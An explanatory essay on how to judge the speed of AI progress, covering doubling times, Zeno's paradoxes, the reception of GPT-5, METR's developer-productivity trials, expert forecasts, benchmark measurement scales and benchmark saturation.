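# Measuring the rate of AI progress: how to judge whether improvement is rapid

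## What does it mean to say that AI is improving rapidly?

The rate of AI progress is how much AI systems improve in a given time. Companies, researchers and governments argue about it partly because it affects how long people have to prepare for systems that could do much of their work. There is no agreed way to measure it. AI systems do many different things, from translating letters to writing software, and they improve at some much faster than others, so any claim about the rate depends on what one chooses to measure.

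People have disagreed for years about how fast AI is improving. In late 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that anyone who eyeballed the rate of improvement would expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely meaning AI that can do anything people can do) by 2026 or 2027, though he thought a mild delay more likely. Critics at the time thought AI was levelling off. They saw little advance in core intelligence since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and they pointed to models that still miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Steve Newman, a software engineer, compared the two views in Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* and concluded that AI was moving fast and that AGI was still a long way off. Those two conclusions are compatible, but explaining why requires some terms.

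A claim about speed needs a measured quantity, a unit, a period and something to compare the result with. Suppose the best score on a test rose by 20 percentage points in twelve months. The quantity is the best score, the unit is the percentage point and the period is a year. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether 20 points is a lot.

Claims that AI is improving rapidly are usually based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most claims about the speed of AI progress concern the frontier, which is the best result any model has achieved by a given date. The frontier is a better measure of progress than an average over all models, because the average would fall whenever a company released a small, cheap model.

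The rate of AI progress is the change in a stated measure of capability per unit of time. Calculating it requires at least two levels, which are values of the measure at particular dates, and the time between them. Every's *After Automation* (2026), an essay by Dan Shipper, cites one level that the research nonprofit METR published in May 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a human expert about four hours. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show how fast AI is improving without a result from another date to compare it with.

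A model's score on launch day cannot by itself show how fast AI is improving, because a rate has to be measured over a period of time. In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that a flying arrow never moves, because it covers no distance at any single instant and time consists of instants. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, is that speed is distance divided by time, which for an instant gives 0/0 and so no number. Whether the arrow is moving at an instant depends on whether it covers any distance over an interval around that instant.

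Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress. A new record is not evidence of acceleration, because progress at a steady rate also produces new records. A car driving away from home at a steady 100 kilometres an hour gets further away every minute without accelerating.

### Growth curves and doubling times

Whether a quantity is accelerating can depend on how one measures its growth, as three kinds of growth show. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the superexponential column below, it is 12 months in the first year, then 6, 4 and 3.

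| Time | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential (doubling time shrinks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 years | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 years | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |

The three columns match after one year, so someone with only the first two measurements could not tell which kind of growth was under way. If the measurements were noisy, it would take longer to tell.

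Whether the exponential column is accelerating depends on how its growth is measured, which causes a lot of confusion. It gains 1 unit, then 2, then 4, then 8, so it accelerates when measured in plain units. But it doubles exactly once each year, so its rate in doublings per year is constant. People who work with doubling times usually use the second measure, and by acceleration they mean that the doubling time is getting shorter.

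Nor does "exponential" mean fast. Savings at 2 percent interest grow exponentially and take about 35 years to double. What matters is the doubling time, and a simple formula turns it into a yearly factor. If a quantity doubles every d days, it doubles 365/d times in a year, so in that year it grows by a factor of

2^(365/d).

A quantity that doubles every 365 days grows by a factor of 2 in a year. With a doubling time of 180 days, the yearly factor is about 4.1; with 120 days, it is about 8.2; and with 90 days, it is about 16.6. Shortening the doubling time from 120 to 90 days therefore doubles the growth over one year, and over two years it raises the total from about 68-fold to 276-fold. A modest error in an estimated doubling time can thus produce a very large error in a forecast. The doubling time in days equals 365 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so tenfold growth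 in a year means a doubling time of about 110 days.

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart. If x₀ is the starting value and t the number of days since the start, then

log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In the table, the base-2 logarithms of the exponential column are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Those of the superexponential column are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, and the line bends upward. Those of the linear column are roughly 0, 1, 1.6, 2, 2.3, so steady linear growth looks on this chart like something running out of steam. A reader who has not checked the axis can easily take a straight line for steady plodding, or a flattening one for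 a stall. All of this also presupposes a quantity that can go on doubling, which a percentage score plainly can't.

### Four comparisons

Whether a rate of progress is rapid depends on the standard. People use at least four, often without saying which, and the same year of progress can be rapid by one standard but not by another.

One way to judge whether AI is improving rapidly is to compare its current progress with its own past trend. The critics of late 2024 were doing this when they said that little had happened since GPT-4. This test is demanding because progress has to speed up to pass it. If some quantity grows eightfold a year for four years, progress has not sped up, though few people would call it slow.

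Progress can also be judged against forecasts, but the result then depends as much on the forecasters as on the machines. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Newman noted how often someone had confidently declared a task far beyond AI, only for AI to do it almost at once. Self-driving cars, by contrast, were years behind predictions even though they had improved enormously. By then, Waymo and Cruise vehicles had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

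The rate of AI progress can be compared with that of other technologies only when the quantities are of the same kind. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, means growth by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. A fall in the price of computing can be compared with a fall in the price of running an AI model, since both are prices, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a model's intelligence to grow faster than a transistor count. Some people instead compare how technologies spread. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debated how far such precedents apply to AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, likened AI to the internet and the Industrial Revolution and expected it to transform the economy gradually, over decades. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, saw a good chance that companies would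 use their systems mainly for AI research and that the decisive change would take only a few years. Their answers differ so much partly because he was estimating the pace of adoption across the economy, while she was estimating the pace of capability gains inside a handful of firms.

The remaining measure is the distance still to go, which Newman wanted to separate from speed. People tend to picture AI either as a speedboat crossing a lake or as a tired rower with a long way left, and they argue only about speed. Newman proposed a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is moving fast but still has far to go.

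Newman thinks the ocean is wide because of how people test AI. A task is easy to evaluate if it needs little outside context and has clear right and wrong answers, like a bar exam. Such tasks are also the easiest to train an AI on. So the tests cluster where AI is strongest, and nobody scores it on work it can't yet attempt, such as Newman's examples of managing a room of third-graders and turning round an underperforming team. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to sweep the Games. Then somebody notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate, and that it only executes plans written in advance, so its medals don't show whether it could play tennis or volleyball.

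Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a similar worry about GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that even a benchmark made this carefully is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a job.

Newman conceded that his argument was suggestive, not proof. One reader replied that it showed that timelines are hard to predict, but not that AGI is distant. That seems right, because not knowing how far away AGI is isn't evidence that it is far away. Another reader objected that several of the examples depended more on access than on intelligence, and that a model given the team's emails and chat history might diagnose the team's troubles quite well. Later events partly support this objection. By May 2026, Every had AI agents in its office chat that turned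 messy internal discussions into memos and product recommendations, though Shipper also found that agents worked less well the further they got from a human in charge of them.

The boat comparison also wrongly suggests a constant speed, at which a journey ten times as long takes ten times as long. Under exponential growth, a tenfold increase in the distance adds only about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at a doubling time of 120 days. An error about distance would then matter far less than Newman's picture implies. But this calculation holds only if AGI can be reached through further growth in the quantity that is doubling, which Newman doubted. He expected some missing abilities, such as long-term memory, to need new ideas, much as extended reasoning in OpenAI's o1 model had needed a new training method and had not come simply from making models larger. Anyone who uses a measured doubling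 time to predict when AGI will arrive has to answer this objection.

Anyone who uses the rate of progress to predict an arrival date also has to define the endpoint. Cotra distinguished the day AI replaces the last human job, which the most cautious professions will delay, from the day explosive consequences first begin somewhere. The same rate of progress gives very different dates for the two.

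### Zeno's runners

Zeno left two other puzzles about runners who keep moving but supposedly never arrive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* describes one of them, the Dichotomy, in which a runner heads for a goal one metre away. The runner must first cover half a metre, then half of what is left, and so on without end. Some distance always remains, so Zeno concludes that the runner never reaches the goal.

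In the other puzzle, Achilles chases a tortoise that has a head start. By the time he gets to where the tortoise was, it has crawled a little further, and when he reaches that new place, it has moved on again. He always has another gap to close, so by Zeno's reasoning he never overtakes it.

A common reading is that both arguments rely on the belief that infinitely many distances must add up to an infinite distance. They need not. Suppose the first step has length a and every later step is r times the one before, with r between 0 and 1. After n steps the total is a(1−rⁿ)/(1−r). As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches

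a/(1−r).

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Achilles runs at 1 metre per second, and the tortoise crawls at 0.1 metres per second and starts 0.9 metres ahead. To reach each point the tortoise has just left, Achilles runs 0.9 metres, then 0.09 metres, then 0.009 metres, and so on. These distances form a geometric series with first term a = 0.9 and ratio r = 0.1, so their sum is a/(1 − r) = 0.9/0.9 = 1 metre, and Achilles draws level after one second.

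Shrinking steps don't always have a finite sum. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... keep getting smaller, but their sum grows without limit. The time each step takes also matters. Aristotle pointed out that each shorter stretch takes the runner less time. If Achilles spent a full second on every catch-up, however short, he would keep getting closer to the one-metre mark but never reach it.

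Writers on AI have borrowed Zeno's paradoxes to make several different claims. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote* reports that Shipper casts the AI model as Achilles and humanity as a tortoise with a fifty-yard start, to argue that the goal keeps moving. The Dichotomy can be used to claim that each advance is smaller than the last and that AI is nearing a ceiling. Its finite sum can also be used to argue that steps too small to impress anybody may still cover the whole distance. Checking for a ceiling would require knowing the ratio between successive steps, while Shipper's version depends on how fast the tortoise is going.

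## How far can impressions and expectations be trusted?

Most people judge a new AI model by trying it, or reading what others made of it, and comparing it with what they had hoped for. They don't measure how much it improved on the previous model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people judged it this way at the same time, and a good number decided that progress had stalled.

### The reception of GPT-5

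In the New Yorker article *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport made a detailed case for a stall in AI progress. He attributed the large advances of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. OpenAI had made each model bigger and trained it on more text. Some time after GPT-4, AI companies found that this was bringing diminishing returns, and from about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to keep improving AI products, but not to bring more leaps like the one to GPT-4.

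Newport also doubted that higher test scores meant much in practice. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 a lot more useful than those of 2024. Within days of the release, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back.

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that GPT-5 and GPT-4 had been judged against different baselines. Critics compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, while people in 2023 had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-3 came out 34 months before GPT-4, and even the first ChatGPT ran on a model that was nearly a year old.

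Lovely compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. The price of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from $37.50 to $3.44.

New Scientist had reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Its reporter gave Lovely two examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4 scored 67 and GPT-5 scored 93.4. These figures are a poor guide to whether progress slowed. After GPT-4, only 14 points remained to be gained on MMLU, so no later model could repeat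 its 42-point jump. Researchers call this problem saturation. It occurs when the best models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them.

Other defenders of GPT-5 argued that OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently and hadn't made it much bigger. If so, its modest gains were weak evidence that making models bigger no longer helped much. They also thought people who wanted GPT-4o back mostly missed its personality, which had little to do with how capable it was.

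### Comparing the generations

Epoch AI tried to compare the leaps to GPT-4 and GPT-5 more systematically. For each leap, its researchers looked for benchmarks that people in AI often cited at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. They then measured how many percentage points higher the newer model scored. By this method, both models were dramatic improvements on their predecessors.

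The comparison can't show which leap was larger, because Epoch had to use different tests for each. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had meaningful scores were nearly useless by 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 93 percent on MMLU and its o4-mini scored 99 percent on HumanEval. Choosing tests that the older model did badly on also makes a large gain more likely in any generation, because it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

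Epoch acknowledged that choosing the benchmarks was subjective. It also warned that percentage points can be misleading, since going from 90 to 95 percent is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55. It had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the benchmarks, so it used later versions of GPT-4. Those were probably better, which would make the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

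One measure, METR's time horizon, covers all three models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a given probability, here 50 percent. Epoch reported that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gap between releases was five months shorter, so both multiples work out to a doubling time of a little over six months, though Lovely took similar figures as a sign of a relative slowdown. METR has since remeasured time horizons with a larger set of tasks, so the exact multiples are out of date.

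Progress on benchmarks didn't stall afterwards either. Epoch AI estimates a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from its results on many benchmarks. It found that the frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Newport was therefore right that the source of the gains had changed, but the new source has brought faster gains on the index.

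All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and Newport and Marcus doubted that benchmark gains made AI more useful. Answering them requires evidence about people using AI for their own purposes, and most of that evidence is anecdotal.

### Why anecdotes mislead in both directions

Many improvements are invisible to most users because they occur on tasks most users never attempt. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) gives the example of a set of PhD-level science questions. In June 2023, the best model barely did better than guessing. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human experts, and o3 did better still in December. Yet in those same weeks, several large news outlets ran headlines that AI was slowing down.

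People also share the most striking examples, which are a poor guide to how often such answers occur. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day and gets one in 100,000 absurdly wrong, or 100 a day. Halving the error rate would still leave 50 a day, enough to fill a social media feed. A sceptic can therefore keep finding new blunders for years while the system gets steadily more reliable, and an enthusiast can keep finding brilliant answers from a system that is usually mediocre.

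Some widely shared AI failures come from questions written to make models fail. After GPT-5 came out, critics circulated old riddles with a detail changed so that the familiar answer was wrong. A model that gives the familiar answer anyway has a real weakness, but users rarely ask such questions except to make a model fail.

Readers who commented on the two articles reported very different experiences. One of Newport's readers, who has a PhD in a very narrow field, found ChatGPT terrible at almost everything the field involves. This reader's employer provided only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. At another reader's suggestion, the specialist tried GPT-5's reasoning mode on a puzzle from work and got confident nonsense with made-up references, one of which cited the person who had posed the puzzle. Under Lovely's reply, someone else credited GPT-5 with correctly interpreting brain scans and sketching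 a proof in number theory. Both may be telling the truth, but we can't tell from their accounts how often GPT-5 succeeds at any task. The specialist could check the answers, but a patient usually can't tell whether a plausible reading of a scan is correct.

The choice of comparison can hide progress as well. In *GPT-5*, Peter Wildeford, who has a strong record as a forecaster, judged the model a small step for intelligence. It was about level with the latest Gemini and Grok models on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat Grok 4 on two tests of abstract reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, it improved in line with the existing trend. These results are compatible because, at 14 ECI points a year, a model released four weeks after the previous leader should be ahead by about one point. Epoch's margin of uncertainty for a single model can be wider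 than that. Its 90 percent interval for o1, for example, runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Someone who compares this month's model with last month's will therefore often miss steady progress.

Optimists make mistakes of their own. Time later had to remove from Lovely's article a reference to a paper that MIT had since retracted.

### Can people tell whether AI is helping them?

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR to test whether developers know if AI speeds up their own work. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, took place between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A typical task took about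 two hours.

For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Without the coin flip, developers might have given AI the easy tasks and made it look better than it was. When they could use AI, most of them worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

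so that a negative S means AI saves time.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

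The researchers looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten. Several reasons were specific to the setting. The developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were huge and had strict quality standards. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help people in other settings, and that later models might help these same developers.

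The trial shows that improvement is hard to feel. The developers' estimate was off by 39 percentage points, and they got the direction wrong. People who make errors that large can't be relied on to notice if the next model saves them another 10 percent of their time.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results looked quite different:

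| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the results suggest a large improvement in under a year, but the size of any change is very uncertain. Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The interval for returning developers also overlaps slightly with the first trial's.

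METR thinks the second trial probably understates how much AI helps, because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that this way of measuring the effect had become unreliable.

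The follow-up therefore makes it wrong to cite the 19 percent slowdown as a fact about current AI, but it doesn't give a reliable new estimate. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it now helps them, but not strong evidence, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping.

Surveys give larger numbers. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even though the project hardly needs one.

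METR also asked the workers to look back. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These estimates at least give a rate of change. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the exaggeration cancels out and the multiplier still rose by about half, but nobody knows whether they do. The 1.3 may be too high, because March 2025 falls within the period of the first trial, when AI was slowing developers down. However, that trial measured time, not value, and involved different people.

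Seven respondents in the survey gave a multiplier of at least ten on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Forecasts as a yardstick

Written forecasts are a more reliable record of what people expected than their memories are. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected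 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on an earlier set of problems. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same tendency in earlier research on three other benchmarks.

However, one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before. That is a reasonable objection to calling the result a four-year leap. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, though, because the question was about the best score by a single model, and a score of 14 percent is only about two problems.

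Another group of forecasters did much better. AI Digest, a website about AI, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at time of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
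| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were less bold than the starting scores suggest, because o3, announced while the survey was under way, had already raised the best score to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. The forecasters were still close on most of the benchmarks, though too low on Cybench and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. They did worse outside the benchmarks, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

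These respondents already believed that AI was moving fast, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. So a year of progress that would have surprised a cautious expert was roughly what they had predicted. But good forecasts of benchmark scores don't show that someone is right about when AI will match people at everything. Respondents who expected that by 2030 forecast the scores about as well as those who expected it later.

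Forecasts of when general AI will arrive seem to point the other way. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has one question about a "weakly general" AI system and another about a more demanding "general" one. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast for the first question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2027. By June 2026, it was June 2028. The date slipped 14 months in less than 10 months, so the expected wait grew from about 20 months to about 24.

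It is less clear that the slide continued. Another Metaculus reading from mid-2026 gives September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had put the stronger one at July 2032, so on this reading its date moved earlier. The dates have shifted much more than this in the past. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for the stronger system went from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year.

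Even if the dates did slip, that wouldn't contradict the finding that experts underestimate benchmark progress. The stronger Metaculus question requires a system that can pass a tough Turing test, in which a human questioner tries to expose it as a machine, and that has robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. Someone could be astonished by AI's progress in programming and still push the date back because robots were lagging. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact over roughly the same period, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. An arrival date depends on how much progress is still needed as well as how fast AI is improving, so it is hard to tell which of the two a shift in the date reflects.

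### What anecdotes are good for

A single success can show that something is possible. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best model tested solved none of the benchmark's hard problems without outside tools. GPT-5.2 has since solved five, which is enough to show that language models can solve such problems but far too few to estimate precisely how often. Someone still has to check that each answer is right, that the model hadn't seen it before and that no person guided the model to it. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a different sort of capability from one that succeeds half the time.

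A single failure shows that a particular system can make that mistake, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to rely on it. But it doesn't show that AI can't do the task, because a newer model, or the same model with better instructions, might succeed. Newport's reader, for example, had been judging AI by the models an employer happened to pay for.

Anecdotes can also reveal flaws in a measurement. One developer in METR's second trial admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, for fear of having to do them the slow way. That remark is weak evidence of AI's average effect, but it explains why the trial was likely to underestimate it.

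Measuring speed takes the same tasks given to models from different dates, which is what benchmarks provide.

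## What can a benchmark score say about speed?

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model solves. People plot the best percentages over time and take the slope of the line as the speed of progress. The slope measures speed only if every ten-point gain represents the same amount of improvement, which is usually not the case.

### Three kinds of scale

Temperature shows what is missing. Someone who calls Monday cold, Tuesday mild and Wednesday hot is using an ordinal scale, which gives the order but not the size of the gaps. Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to say that a kettle is heating by five degrees a minute, or faster than before. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. That comparison requires a ratio scale such as kelvin, which starts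 at absolute zero. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise from about 283 to 293 kelvin, or 3.5 percent.

Different claims about AI progress require different measurement scales. An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Measuring a rate of progress or its acceleration requires an interval scale, because it involves comparing gaps between scores. Calling a model "twice as capable" as another, or giving a doubling time for capability, requires a ratio scale.

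Percent solved is a ratio scale for counting solved tasks, but not for ability. A cook who can make 60 of the 100 recipes in a book isn't necessarily twice as good as one who can make 30. If half the recipes are omelettes, a beginner who learns to make an omelette gains 50 recipes in an afternoon. The main part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, originally had 300 problems, so a jump of 20 points meant 60 more solved. The score would rise by the same amount whether the model had become much better at mathematics in general or had learned one technique that all 60 problems needed.

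At best, these scores rank models by ability without showing how far apart they are. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 20, 40 and 60 percent. Their abilities, in some true unit, might be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 10, or 1, 9 and 10. Progress would be steady in the first case, accelerating in the second and slowing in the third, and all three fit the scores. Even the ranking can be doubtful, because one model may beat another on the easier problems and lose on the harder ones. Their order then depends on how many of each the designers included.

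Benchmarks can roughly rank models and show when AI first manages a particular kind of task. But a score of 50 percent on a mathematics benchmark doesn't mean that AI is halfway to automating mathematics, and extending the trend in scores doesn't show when AI will reach a given level of ability.

A more radical version of this argument is that better tests wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose every extra point on a mathematics test took the same extra skill at answering questions. Equal gains in score still wouldn't necessarily be equal gains in mathematical ability, because that also includes skills like judging which questions are worth asking, and nobody knows how to convert one skill into the other. We can say that a typist who manages 80 words a minute is twice as fast as one who manages 40 because a typing test measures speed itself, but no test measures general capability that directly.

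That is a good reason to distrust precise claims about speed, but it doesn't make the size of a gain meaningless. People can often compare gaps they can't measure. The gap in ability between a schoolchild and a mathematics professor is plainly larger than the gap between two professors. And for someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, percent solved is already the right unit. If a company's software bugs were like those in SWE-bench Verified, a model scoring 80 percent would fix twice as many of them as one scoring 40. Temperature also lacked a good scale at first. People had to improve thermometers and theories of heat together, and something similar may yet happen with AI.

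### How steady progress can look like a surge and a stall

A made-up example shows how much a benchmark can distort the rate of progress. Suppose AI's ability rises by exactly one unit every quarter. Its chance of solving a task depends on the gap between its ability A and the task's difficulty D:

chance = 1/(1 + e^(−(A−D))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27 percent when ability is one unit below. Here are the expected scores on three benchmarks that differ only in task difficulty.

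| Quarter | Ability | All tasks at difficulty 4 | Half at difficulty 1, half at 7 | Spread evenly from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2% | 13% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 37% | 29% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 45% | 39% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 73% | 55% | 61% |
| 6 | 6 | 88% | 63% | 71% |
| 7 | 7 | 95% | 75% | 81% |
| 8 | 8 | 98% | 87% | 89% |

Ability rises by one unit every quarter, but the score on the first benchmark follows an S-curve. It gains 3 points in the first quarter, 23 in each of the fourth and fifth, and 3 in the last. Someone watching this benchmark would say after a year that progress had become about eight times as fast, and after two years that it had nearly stopped.

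The second benchmark's score rises 12 points a quarter at first, but only 5 a quarter in the middle, when AI has solved most of the easy tasks and can't yet do the hard ones. Then the gains recover. So the second benchmark shows a slowdown exactly when the first shows a surge.

The third benchmark comes closest to the truth, with gains of 8 to 11 points a quarter, because its difficulty levels are evenly spaced in units of ability. Designers of real benchmarks can't easily arrange this because they don't have such a unit.

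We could undo the distortion if we knew that all the tasks were equally hard. For a score p, the quantity ln(p/(1−p)) rises by exactly one unit a quarter on the first benchmark. On the second, it rises by steps that shrink from about 0.8 to 0.2 and then grow again, so the correction works only if we know the mix of task difficulties. Researchers can try to estimate difficulty by combining many benchmarks, but that requires further assumptions.

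### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark saturates at the flat top of the S-curve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks to find out how common saturation is. Most of them came from large AI developers' reports on their models. They ranged from old reading tests to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

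The researchers called a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores were too close together to distinguish reliably and the best score was near the highest achievable. If only the first condition held, they called the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still score clearly higher. They did not require human-level performance for saturation, since a benchmark can still distinguish between models well beyond that level.

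To measure this, they took the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and divided it by its standard error SE, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than chance would produce. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers counted as high saturation. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above.

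The index only measures how close the leading models' scores are to each other, so it doesn't show that AI has nearly mastered half of all benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues didn't know the highest achievable score on each benchmark, so they used the best score so far instead. Five models tied at 40 percent would therefore get a high index, and the researchers warn against treating such a task as solved.

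The result also depends on how they calculated chance variation. By default, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that the index wouldn't depend too heavily on the size of the test. If the best model scores 92 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90, their method gives an index of about 0.95, which is very high. The usual standard error for 400 questions would give about 0.38, which they would call moderate.

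The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55 percent of those more than five years old. The difference is small, and the trend with age wasn't statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

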